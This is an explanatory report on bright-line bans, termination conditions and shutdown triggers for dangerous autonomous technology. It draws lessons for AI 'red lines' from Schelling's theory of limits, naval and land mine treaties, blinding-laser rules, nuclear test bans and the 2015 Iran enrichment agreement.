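# Bright-line prohibitions and shutdown triggers for dangerous autonomous systems: what has been proposed and how it has fared

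## What a bright line is and what it needs to work

A bright-line prohibition is a ban so clear that anyone can recognise a breach without weighing the circumstances. A shutdown trigger is an event or measurement that requires a machine to stop, or someone to stop it. Governments, armed forces and companies have used both to limit dangerous technology that acts without a person directing each step. States wrote early rules of this kind for sea mines in 1907. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and companies have proposed many more for artificial intelligence (AI), usually calling them "red lines".

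The ban on selling alcohol to anyone under 18 is a bright line, because the customer's maturity makes no difference. A termination condition is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a system must stop or someone must stop it. For example, a treadmill stops when the cord clipped to the runner's shirt comes loose. A moratorium is a halt meant to end on a given date or once a stated condition holds, such as a hosepipe ban that lasts until the reservoir is full. An autonomous system carries out a task without a person directing each step, as a robot lawnmower does when it picks its own route round a garden. All three kinds of limit can apply to one machine. The mower's owner might bar it from the flower beds, fit a switch that stops the blades when a child lifts it, and keep it in the shed until the young hedgehogs have left.

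### Rules and standards

Lawyers class a bright line as a rule, as opposed to a standard. "Drive no faster than 30 miles an hour" is a rule, while "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Kaplow (1992) analysed the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard required afterwards, such as whether a driver's speed was safe on that road in that weather. A rule therefore usually takes lawmakers more work to write but drivers and courts less work to interpret.

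A rule's advantage is predictability. A driver can read a speed limit off a sign, and a camera can detect a breach. Kaplow argued that people are also more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are about to do.

A bright line is a rule that its drafters have deliberately kept simple, accepting that it will give bad results in some cases. A 30 mph speed limit slows a doctor on an empty road at dawn, which lawyers call over-inclusion, and permits 29 mph on black ice outside a school, which they call under-inclusion. Lawmakers can reduce both by adding detail, such as separate limits for ice or for ambulances, but every addition gives people something more to argue about.

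The case for a bright line against a disaster that may happen only once is that the line is set in advance. Under a standard, a court works out what was required only after the event. That can guide later drivers after a car accident, but it can do little about a pathogen that has already been released. Considering only the work of drafting it, a rule for such a disaster seems a poor choice, because so few people will ever consult it.

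Regulators may, however, know too little to write good specific rules. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction between rules and principles to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They concluded that specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. They advised regulators to begin mostly with principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", watch closely how developers comply, and add rules as knowledge grows. Their advice depends on premises they list, including that AI risks are poorly understood and that regulators lack expertise and information. They accept that anyone who disputes those premises may prefer more rules from the start.

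### Why "none" is easier to keep than "a few"

Fit matters less when the parties to a limit distrust each other and need above all to settle on the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling based his account of limits in war on that need. In *Bargaining, Communication, Limited War*, a chapter of a book first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) used the example of poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War refrained from using. The restraint had antecedents, but he thought it was largely tacit, with each side abstaining because it expected the other to do the same.

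If the two sides had tried to settle on "some gas", they would have had to agree how much, where and against whom. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have been fairer than a total ban. But neither side could have known which limit the other had in mind, whereas "no gas" required no guessing. Schelling concluded that when adversaries cannot negotiate fully, their limits must differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree".

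An appendix to the same book applies the argument to nuclear weapons through a game. Several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize only if all their papers match. Schelling predicted that clever limits on size, target or rate of fire would get few matches or none, while simple, all-or-nothing limits would attract them. He did not claim that the game proved which limits would last, but it did explain why he rejected a common argument of the 1950s, that small nuclear weapons were just another form of artillery and so had made the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons meaningless. Once nuclear weapons came in every size, no size stood out as a stopping place, so "no use at all" was the only limit both sides could find.

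On this account, such a limit holds without a court to enforce it because each side expects the other to observe it, and because nobody can be sure of finding a new limit once the old one is gone. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that people used to compare this reasoning to a recovering alcoholic's refusal of "one little drink". His example was the neutron bomb, a design for a small weapon that would kill by radiation with comparatively little blast. Its opponents feared that, because it was less destructive, commanders would be tempted to use it and would blur the boundary between nuclear and ordinary war.

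Fear of retaliation can explain, without Schelling's theory, why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons on each other. Schelling accepted this and drew his main examples from wars against opponents that had no nuclear weapons, including the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Those cases fit his theory better, though they are few. His theory also allows numerical limits. The 38th parallel, a line of latitude, became a strong focus for stalemate in Korea. Parties who can talk openly and measure the result can agree on almost any figure, as they do with speed limits. Such a limit depends on measurement and enforcement, whereas a limit of "none" can work because it is obvious.

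### Uses, capabilities, inputs and outcomes

A government that wants fewer road deaths could prohibit a use (driving on the pavement), a capability (cars able to exceed 70 miles an hour), an input (engines above a certain size) or an outcome (killing a pedestrian). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts legal prohibitions on AI by capability, use and outcome, and matches each kind to a way of finding breaches. A ban on a capability requires testing the system beforehand, a ban on a use requires watching what people do, and a ban on an outcome relies on incident reports and on holding those responsible liable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes red lines as boundaries on capabilities, impact or types of use.

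For AI, legislators count the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's threshold for a "frontier model", set in a 2025 statute, is ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. Both laws impose extra duties above their thresholds and neither bans training, but a ban could use the same kind of number. It would be the kind of line Schelling thought hard to hold without open agreement, because a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations is not different in kind from one trained with slightly fewer.

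Choosing among the four largely means trading early detection of a breach against forbidding the harm itself. An inspector can count computing power before a model exists, but two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in what they can do. An outcome line names the harm exactly and can put figures on it. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, refers to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no one can confirm a breach of such a line until the harm has occurred.

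Capability lines fall in between. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, described capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because the harm also depends on who uses the system and how well the targets defend themselves. A test can show that a model can help design a weapon without showing how likely an attack is. They also considered phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (a real increase in what a would-be attacker can do) too vague to enforce consistently. But a concrete line can stop matching the danger it stands for, as one researcher warned in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

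### The five parts of a working line

A prohibition needs more than wording to stop anyone. For example, a town might enforce its ban on selling alcohol to minors by testing shops. The forbidden act is the sale. The trigger, the observable event that sets off a response, is a completed purchase by a 16-year-old volunteer. The detector is the inspector who sent the volunteer in. A licensing committee has the authority to act, and the consequence is that the shop loses its licence for three months.

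Removing any one of these parts weakens the ban in a different way. Without an inspector, the town learns of illegal sales only when a parent complains. If the inspector has no committee to report to, nobody acts on the evidence. If the committee has no penalty to impose, it can only send the shopkeeper a letter. A termination condition inside a machine can combine most of the parts in one device. The treadmill's cord, for example, detects the fall and cuts the power before anyone can object. A treaty divides the parts among organisations and governments that may disagree about what happened.

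Laws often omit parts that a bright line needs to work. In a study of twenty jurisdictions, which did not include the United States or China, Schwab and colleagues found 39 absolute bans relevant to general-purpose AI, 27 of which name no means of detecting violations. Conditional bans name one more often, because they tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors. When a ban names no means of detection, nobody has a standing duty to look for violations. It may still be enforceable, since many of the absolute bans are in criminal statutes and the police can act on a complaint. The study also found that eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

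### An invented example: six alarms a year

Even a line with all five parts can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory tests an autonomous system ten times a week, or 520 times a year, to see whether it has crossed a forbidden line. The system has actually crossed the line in one of those 520 cases. The test detects 90% of real crossings and raises an alarm in 1% of harmless cases.

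Over a year the laboratory should expect 0.9 true alarms (90% of one real crossing) and about 5.2 false ones (1% of 519 harmless cases), so about 15% of its roughly six alarms would be real. The test is fairly good, but harmless cases outnumber real crossings by 519 to one, so even a 1% error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

The laboratory can loosen the trigger so that weaker signs set it off, or tighten it so that only strong signs do. The error rates in the top and bottom rows below are also invented.

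| Trigger | Crossings detected | Harmless cases raising an alarm | Alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | One crossing missed every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened | 99% | 5% | 27 | 4% | 100 years |
| Original | 90% | 1% | 6 | 15% | 10 years |
| Tightened | 60% | 0.1% | 1 | 54% | 2.5 years |

Loosening the trigger adds about 21 alarms a year and catches an extra 0.09 crossings, or about 230 more stoppages for each additional crossing caught. That may be worthwhile if a stoppage takes an hour and a crossing could destroy a city, but probably not if each stoppage shuts a power station. Whoever sets the trigger has to weigh this in advance so that staff don't have to when the alarm sounds. But if 26 in 27 alarms are false, staff who have dealt with them for a year will be inclined to wait and see.

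The laboratory could reduce false alarms by running a second test after each alarm. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 94% of double alarms would be real, but the pair would catch only 81% of crossings. In practice, whatever caused an error in the first test may well cause the same error in the second.

### Definition, enforcement and erosion

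In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, Schelling described a child whose parents forbid him to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, arguing that no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades gradually deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

The parents' rule runs into three problems that trouble nearly every fixed limit. The first is definition, or saying what "in the water" means before someone tests it. Schelling thought most commitments were ambiguous in their details, often because nobody could spell them all out. The second is enforcement, or getting someone to act on a breach that everybody can see. Schelling observed that no state starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, so every commitment has some threshold below which it does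 not operate, and outsiders can seldom tell where that threshold is. The third is erosion, the weakening of a line over time through exceptions, redefinition, non-use, withdrawal or technical change. A rival can erode a line by probing it, which means trespassing a little, calling it an accident if he meets resistance, and treating it as a precedent if he does not.

A total ban leaves less room for this than a partial one because there is no permitted amount to stretch, but opponents can still work against it openly. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. Later that year President Eisenhower approved a policy paper under which nuclear weapons would be as available as other munitions. Neither step removed the inhibition against using them,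 and by 2005 Schelling judged that the taboo had become a tradition that was almost universally recognized.

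## Mines and lasers, 1907 to 2026: the first rules for weapons that act unattended

A contact mine explodes when a ship's hull touches it, whoever owns the ship and even if the war is over. Navies first used such mines extensively in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The mines kept damaging merchant ships after the fighting stopped, according to *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), Chatham House's summary of a workshop of legal experts.

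At the Hague peace conference of 1907, Britain, then the strongest naval power, wanted to ban contact mines outside the coastal waters of the countries at war. Most governments would not give up such an effective weapon, as *Naval mines* (2017) recounts. They settled for Hague Convention VIII, which contains three termination conditions. Unanchored mines had to become harmless "one hour at most" after the minelayer lost control of them, anchored mines as soon as they broke loose from their moorings, and torpedoes once they had missed. The one-hour limit let a warship drop mines behind it to escape a pursuer without endangering ships that passed later.

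An engineer could test a mine against these conditions, and no officer had to do anything to meet them once the mine was in the water. The rest of the convention was looser. It barred navies from mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a navy could comply by naming a second object. Countries without suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Nobody was responsible for inspecting mines or punishing breaches, and the convention applied only if every country in the war had joined it. Ernest Satow, a British delegate, objected that belligerents had in effect received "a permission to strew the high seas with mines" (quoted in *The Use of Submarine Mines*, 1915).

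### The Hague rules in two world wars

On 11 August 1914, a week after Britain entered the First World War, its embassy in Washington warned neutral shipping about German mines in the North Sea. In the same note, reproduced in *Papers relating to maritime danger zones*, the embassy added that the Admiralty felt free "to adopt similar measures in self defence". Twelve days later the Admiralty announced that the German mines did not become harmless after a set number of hours, although the convention required it, and that Britain had so far laid no mines. These were a belligerent's accusations, and the convention provided no inspector to check them. Neutral Italy also protested to Austria that September, after floating mines reportedly destroyed several Italian fishing boats in the Adriatic.

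British restraint did not last, and by 1918 the Allies were laying a 250-mile barrage of mines between Scotland and Norway. The Naval Submarine League records that the American cruiser *Baltimore* worked on it as a minelayer for four months. The barrage mined the open sea on the scale that Satow had feared, but it was not in itself a breach, because anchored mines were lawful if they became harmless on breaking loose.

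The 1907 convention covers only "automatic contact mines", so many mines used in the Second World War fell outside it, including German mines that a ship's magnetic field could set off without contact. The convention has also never strictly applied in a war, because every war since 1907 has included at least one belligerent that was not a party to it. Levie (1972) judged in *Mine Warfare and International Law* that both world wars had amply shown the rules to be insufficient.

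The rules nevertheless outlived the wars. Chatham House describes them as customary law, which binds all states whether or not they signed, and the convention is still the only treaty governing naval mines. Sweden later proposed a new treaty but found little support. In 1949 the International Court of Justice drew on broader principles, citing "elementary considerations of humanity", when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in the Corfu Channel. The judgment gave Britain a remedy after the explosions but did not ensure that drifting mines would disarm themselves.

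### A time limit for land mines

In 1996, governments again tried a termination condition, this time for land mines and with numerical limits. They did so under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus. The convention's *Amended Protocol II* covers, among other things, anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Soldiers can't record exactly where each of these mines lands, so it matters more that they expire by themselves.

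The protocol's technical annex requires two mechanisms. The first destroys the mine, and makers must design it so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The second is a back-up that deactivates the mine, for instance when a battery runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 mines, this allows up to 1,000 to remain unexploded after 30 days and up to 10 to still work after 120 days. If the first mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up must disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000. The disabled mines still contain explosive, and a farmer who finds one of the 1,000 cannot tell whether it still works, so mine clearers have to treat them all as live.

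Field results can also differ from a design standard. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing anti-tank and anti-personnel mines in the Gulf War of 1991. The General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found well over a thousand of them unexploded. This does not show that the mines would have failed the protocol's later 30-day limit, which would have allowed 11,800 of the 118,000 to remain unexploded. But the count is a minimum from one sector, and it does not show how many of the mines would still have exploded if stepped on.

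The protocol also let governments delay compliance by up to nine years for mines they already had, and Belarus made a declaration under that provision in 2004. Troops could still lay long-lived mines by hand if they fenced, marked and guarded the area. The protocol entered into force in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. The protocol has no inspectorate to test the mines' failure rates.

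### Why many states preferred a complete ban

Campaigners wanted a prohibition without exceptions, but the CCW worked by consensus, so the states that used mines most could block one. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a finished ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article, describes this as a deliberate decision to go around the consensus process, made with campaign groups and a coalition of small and middle powers. On 3 and 4 December 1997, before the CCW's weaker protocol had entered into force, 122 countries signed the ban. The CCW still works by consensus, and its November 2026 conference fell short of a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

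There were practical arguments for banning all mines rather than allowing those that self-destruct. A self-destructing mine is as dangerous to a child as any other until its time runs out. An inspector would need a sample of mines and months of trials to check how often they fail to self-destruct, whereas a single mine in a warehouse is evidence against a government that has promised to keep none. Requiring self-destruction also favours armies that can afford modern mines, and it gave poorer armies little reason to give up their cheap ones. Schelling's point about poison gas also applies, since armies that disagree about an acceptable failure rate can still recognise a ban on all mines as a clear limit.

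Some governments, however, thought mines were militarily necessary, especially where a small force had to slow a large one. The United States sought exceptions for Korea and for the anti-personnel mines it packed with anti-tank mines, did not get them, and stayed out of the treaty. A 1996 study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reviewed the use of anti-personnel mines since 1940 and concluded that their military value was limited. The disagreement over whether mines were necessary resumed in 2025.

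Members of the Ottawa Treaty agree "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and they may not attach reservations. Amended Protocol II covers mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, but the Ottawa text drops "primarily", which a government might have used to exempt a mine with a second purpose. Mines meant for vehicles remain lawful. Charges that a soldier sets off by hand are also lawful, even if they are similar to banned mines, because the treaty prohibits only mines triggered by their victims.

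### What changed under the ban

The clearest evidence of an effect is the destruction of stockpiles. By 2025, 94 member states had together destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Not all of those mines would have been laid. Global Rift gives the number of states with mined land as 99 in 1999 and 57 in 2024, but *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, puts the total at 65 or more in a broader count that includes other areas and suspected contamination.

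Casualty totals depend heavily on where wars are being fought, so they are a poor measure of whether treaty members keep their promises. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013, then rose again. The Monitor counted 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that 1,891 of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, and 1,602 were in Syria, where people were returning to mined areas after the fall of the Assad government. Improvised mines, many of them made by armed groups that no treaty has stopped, caused the most casualties in 2024, but casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines also tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540.

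Landmine Monitor found that the governments of Russia and Myanmar used mines extensively, and that those of Iran and North Korea used them along their borders. None of the four is a member of the treaty. Members have a better record, but some have not complied fully. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still held mines in 2025. Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying new mines on their disputed border, which Cambodia denied. In such cases the treaty relies on questions, fact-finding and embarrassment. The campaigners who write the Monitor do much of the detection, but they cannot punish anyone.

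### Withdrawals and a suspension

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five border Russia. Notices take effect after six months, so the Baltic states left by the end of December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* called this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

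The five cited the "security situation in our region" and argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had fundamentally changed their circumstances. Russia was never bound by the ban and has laid mines extensively in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that at least 22 member states, the ICRC, the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed deep concern. The objectors' strongest argument is that a weapons ban has to hold when war threatens, because otherwise it applies only when nobody wants the weapon. The five governments reply that they would be keeping the ban while facing a neighbour that ignores it.

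The treaty permitted these withdrawals. A state can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice period expires, it remains bound until the conflict ends. This rule gives a government that fears invasion a reason to withdraw early.

Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw that way. On 21 July 2025 it announced it would suspend the treaty's operation until the war ended. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The Monitor's editors replied that the words "under any circumstances" include wartime and that the treaty permits no unilateral exemptions (UNOG Newsroom, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025). The Monitor found increasing signs of Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, and its 2026 edition listed Ukraine among the users. The United States, which had halted exports of anti-personnel mines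 in 1992, announced two transfers to Ukraine in late 2024.

Membership stood at 166 before the five left. With the accession of Lebanon it is now 162, and Ukraine is still counted.

Lithuania had already taken a similar step in March 2025, when it became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty inspired, according to MAG, by the mine ban. A cluster munition scatters many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode on landing can go off later, as mines do. Lithuania had no cluster munitions, but its government argued that they were effective against massed attackers and that it could not safely renounce a weapon Russia was using in Ukraine. Dozens of states and the ICRC objected, fearing that other countries would also leave.

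### Lasers that blind

Governments banned blinding lasers before armies had deployed them widely. Unlike a mine, a blinding laser is normally aimed by a person. In October 1995 the CCW's parties adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye behind ordinary glasses. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject in the 1980s, and the ICRC then brought together doctors, lawyers and military specialists, who described injuries that surgeons could not repair.

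Consensus was possible partly because few governments had much to lose. China was already marketing a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army was developing one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. But no army had built its tactics around such weapons, and cheap copies could blind any army's soldiers. In September 1995 the Pentagon removed a likely veto by renouncing lasers designed to blind permanently, and it cancelled the rifle-mounted system soon afterwards.

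Protocol IV also permits the lasers militaries most wanted. Rangefinders, target designators and lasers that disable an enemy's cameras remain lawful, even if they blind someone by accident. Dazzlers, which impair sight only temporarily, are lawful too. A breach therefore depends on what the designers intended and how long the injury lasts, and the protocol has no inspectors to establish either.

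The ban has still largely held, with no confirmed battlefield use of a weapon built to blind permanently. Weak demand may explain this as much as the law does, since an army that can lawfully dazzle a gunner or burn out a gunsight gains little by permanently blinding the gunner. Disputes have arisen over lasers reported to have caused lesser eye injuries. In 2018 the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two airmen, and in 2023 the Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese ship's laser had temporarily blinded members of a crew. China rejected both accusations.

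## Nuclear weapons, 1963 to 2026: test bans, enrichment limits and human control of launch

The protocols on mines and lasers set limits but appointed no one to check compliance. Nuclear negotiators usually argued about verification first, and the outcome determined what they banned. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

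### Where the test-ban line fell

Aircraft can collect radioactive dust from an open-air nuclear explosion thousands of miles away. But in 1963 seismologists on another continent could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from a small earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors inside the Soviet Union. They had reduced their demand to seven visits a year, while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three and suspected that the inspectors would be spies. Neither side moved further, so they banned the tests that each could detect from outside and continued testing underground.

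All three governments stopped testing above ground. France and China did not sign, and continued until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty spared people a great deal of fallout but did little to slow the arms race. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a post from an international doctors' movement, recounts how the nuclear powers went on developing new weapons through underground tests. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests to date took place underground.

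In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty capping underground tests at 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. In the 1980s American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap. They had estimated Soviet yields partly from experience in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the shaking than at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion could look larger than it was. In 1988 each side's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990, after the two governments had agreed how to measure yields.

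The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further by banning every nuclear explosion. Its negotiators failed to reach the required consensus, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. President Clinton signed it with the pen that Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

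The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first, which in effect gives each of them a veto. Nine ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

This matters most for inspections, because inspectors can visit a suspicious site at short notice only once the treaty is in force. The treaty's monitoring network is already running, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified, according to a February 2026 statement from the treaty's organisation (CTBTO, 2026). The network detects vibrations in the ground, sea and air and samples the air for radioactive material. The lack of inspections had led governments to narrow the 1963 ban. The complete ban they wrote in 1996 provides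 for inspections, but they have had to rely on it without them.

### What counts as zero

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Its negotiators discussed for years how much explosive power to permit in small tests and then settled on none, the sort of limit Schelling would have expected. *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (Kimball, 2019) traced this "zero-yield" understanding through public statements by the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

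An experiment can split some atoms and still count as zero yield. In a chain reaction, splitting atoms release neutrons that split further atoms. If 100 atoms split in the first generation and each generation is 0.9 times as large as the one before, the numbers fall to 90, 81 and so on, and the reaction dies out after about 1,000 splittings. Such a reaction is called subcritical. If each generation is 1.1 times as large, the reaction is supercritical and grows until the material blows itself apart. The five powers understand the treaty to permit subcritical experiments and to ban supercritical ones, including "hydronuclear" tests, which American government advisers defined in 1995 as yielding less than 4 pounds of TNT.

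The distinction is exact in physics, but nobody can observe it from a distance. The monitoring network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, over 250,000 times the size of a 4-pound test. The United States and Russia both run subcritical experiments in underground chambers at their old test sites, so satellite images may look much the same whether or not an experiment crosses the line.

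In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard, partly because it had not affirmed that standard. Kimball replied that Russia had affirmed it repeatedly, including in a 2017 article by its deputy foreign minister. That June the agency said more firmly that Russian tests had created nuclear yield, but it published no evidence, and Russia denied the accusation.

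The accusation against China was more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tons. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* his claim that China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large cavity that muffles the shock. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American tests.

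The CTBTO confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said they were too far below its threshold to judge the cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a wave pattern consistent with an explosion but could not rule out an earthquake, especially with only one good station to rely on.

Decoupling, which means muffling a test by setting it off in a cavity, makes such cases harder. A cavity in rock could reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, according to a 2012 study by the US National Academies that Liang cites. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. Stations with good records of earlier tests at a site can sometimes detect explosions that small, and a cheating state cannot be sure in advance how well the cavity will work. According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A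 Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), the United States has tried to get better at detecting muffled tests by blowing up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate one.

The military value of a hidden test depends on its size. The National Academies thought that tests just above the supercritical threshold would be useful mainly for checking safety and some simple designs, while tests of 100 to 1,000 tons could help a country improve its weapons. The preparations DiNanno alleged would therefore matter more militarily than a hydronuclear experiment, though any confirmed breach would give other governments a reason to resume testing.

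### The moratorium after October 2025

Although the treaty is not in force, the nuclear powers have mostly chosen not to test. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in October 1991 and the United States in 1992, and France and China held their last acknowledged tests in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), two arms control specialists tried to work out what he meant. The Department of War does not test nuclear weapons; the Department of Energy does, using many methods that involve no nuclear explosion. Listeners disagreed about whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Days later the energy secretary,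 Chris Wright, said the planned tests were "noncritical". Vladimir Putin nevertheless told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests.

The words "equal basis" also tie American policy to what Washington believes its rivals are doing in secret. If the rivals' alleged tests are tiny, an equal response might be a tiny test in a steel vessel, which outsiders would struggle to detect. A full-sized explosion would be unmistakable and would probably prompt other countries to test. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption of testing could set off reciprocal tests, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

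The moratorium still held a year after Trump's announcement. In remarks to diplomats in October 2026, published as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball said that no state was openly violating the treaty. Support for the treaty had grown slightly, to 188 signatures and, by the count in Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), 179 ratifications. Kommersant also reported that Russia blames the United States for the treaty's failure to take effect, although Russia's ratification is now one of the nine still needed.

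Kimball wants the nuclear powers to let each other's experts check their test sites without waiting for the treaty to take effect. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency that maintains nuclear warheads, suggested a version of this in which foreign observers would bring radiation detectors to subcritical experiments. Such visits would address the zero-yield dispute directly, because a detector beside the chamber can pick up nuclear reactions too small for a seismometer in another country to register.

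### Iran: a limit with a trigger

In 2015 Iran signed an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that combined a numerical limit with inspections and a penalty. About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share by removing other atoms. For 15 years, the agreement capped enrichment at 3.67%, which is enough to fuel a power reactor. The table shows how many of an original 1,000 atoms would remain after enrichment if a plant kept all seven uranium-235 atoms.

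| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left from 1,000 | Significance for Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1,000 | Natural uranium |
| 3.67% | 191 | The limit in the 2015 agreement |
| 4.5% | 156 | Reached in July 2019 |
| 20% | 35 | Reached in January 2021 |
| 60% | 12 | Reached in April 2021 |
| 90% | 8 | Typical for a weapon |

A plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium must remove 992 of them to reach 90% enrichment, and it has already removed 809 by the time it reaches 3.67%. Counting atoms is only a rough guide to the work involved, but it shows why a limit on the percentage alone would have been weak. The negotiators also capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms and restricted its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. Together these limits were supposed to keep Iran about a year from having enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

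The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored the enrichment plants with cameras, seals and frequent visits. If it requested access to a suspicious site that Iran had not declared, Iran could dispute the request for up to 24 days.

The penalty was the "snapback" of UN sanctions. Normally the Security Council must vote to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Under Resolution 2231, which put the agreement into effect, the old sanctions would instead return 30 days after a party complained of "significant non-performance", unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia could not protect Iran from a complaint by France. The snapback option was to expire on 18 October 2025.

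Iran had no comparable protection. In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within its limits. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed them, a little at a time. In July 2019 it passed the 300-kilogram stockpile cap and then the 3.67% enrichment limit, and said it could reverse these steps if it got the promised economic relief. When the response was mild, it went further. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

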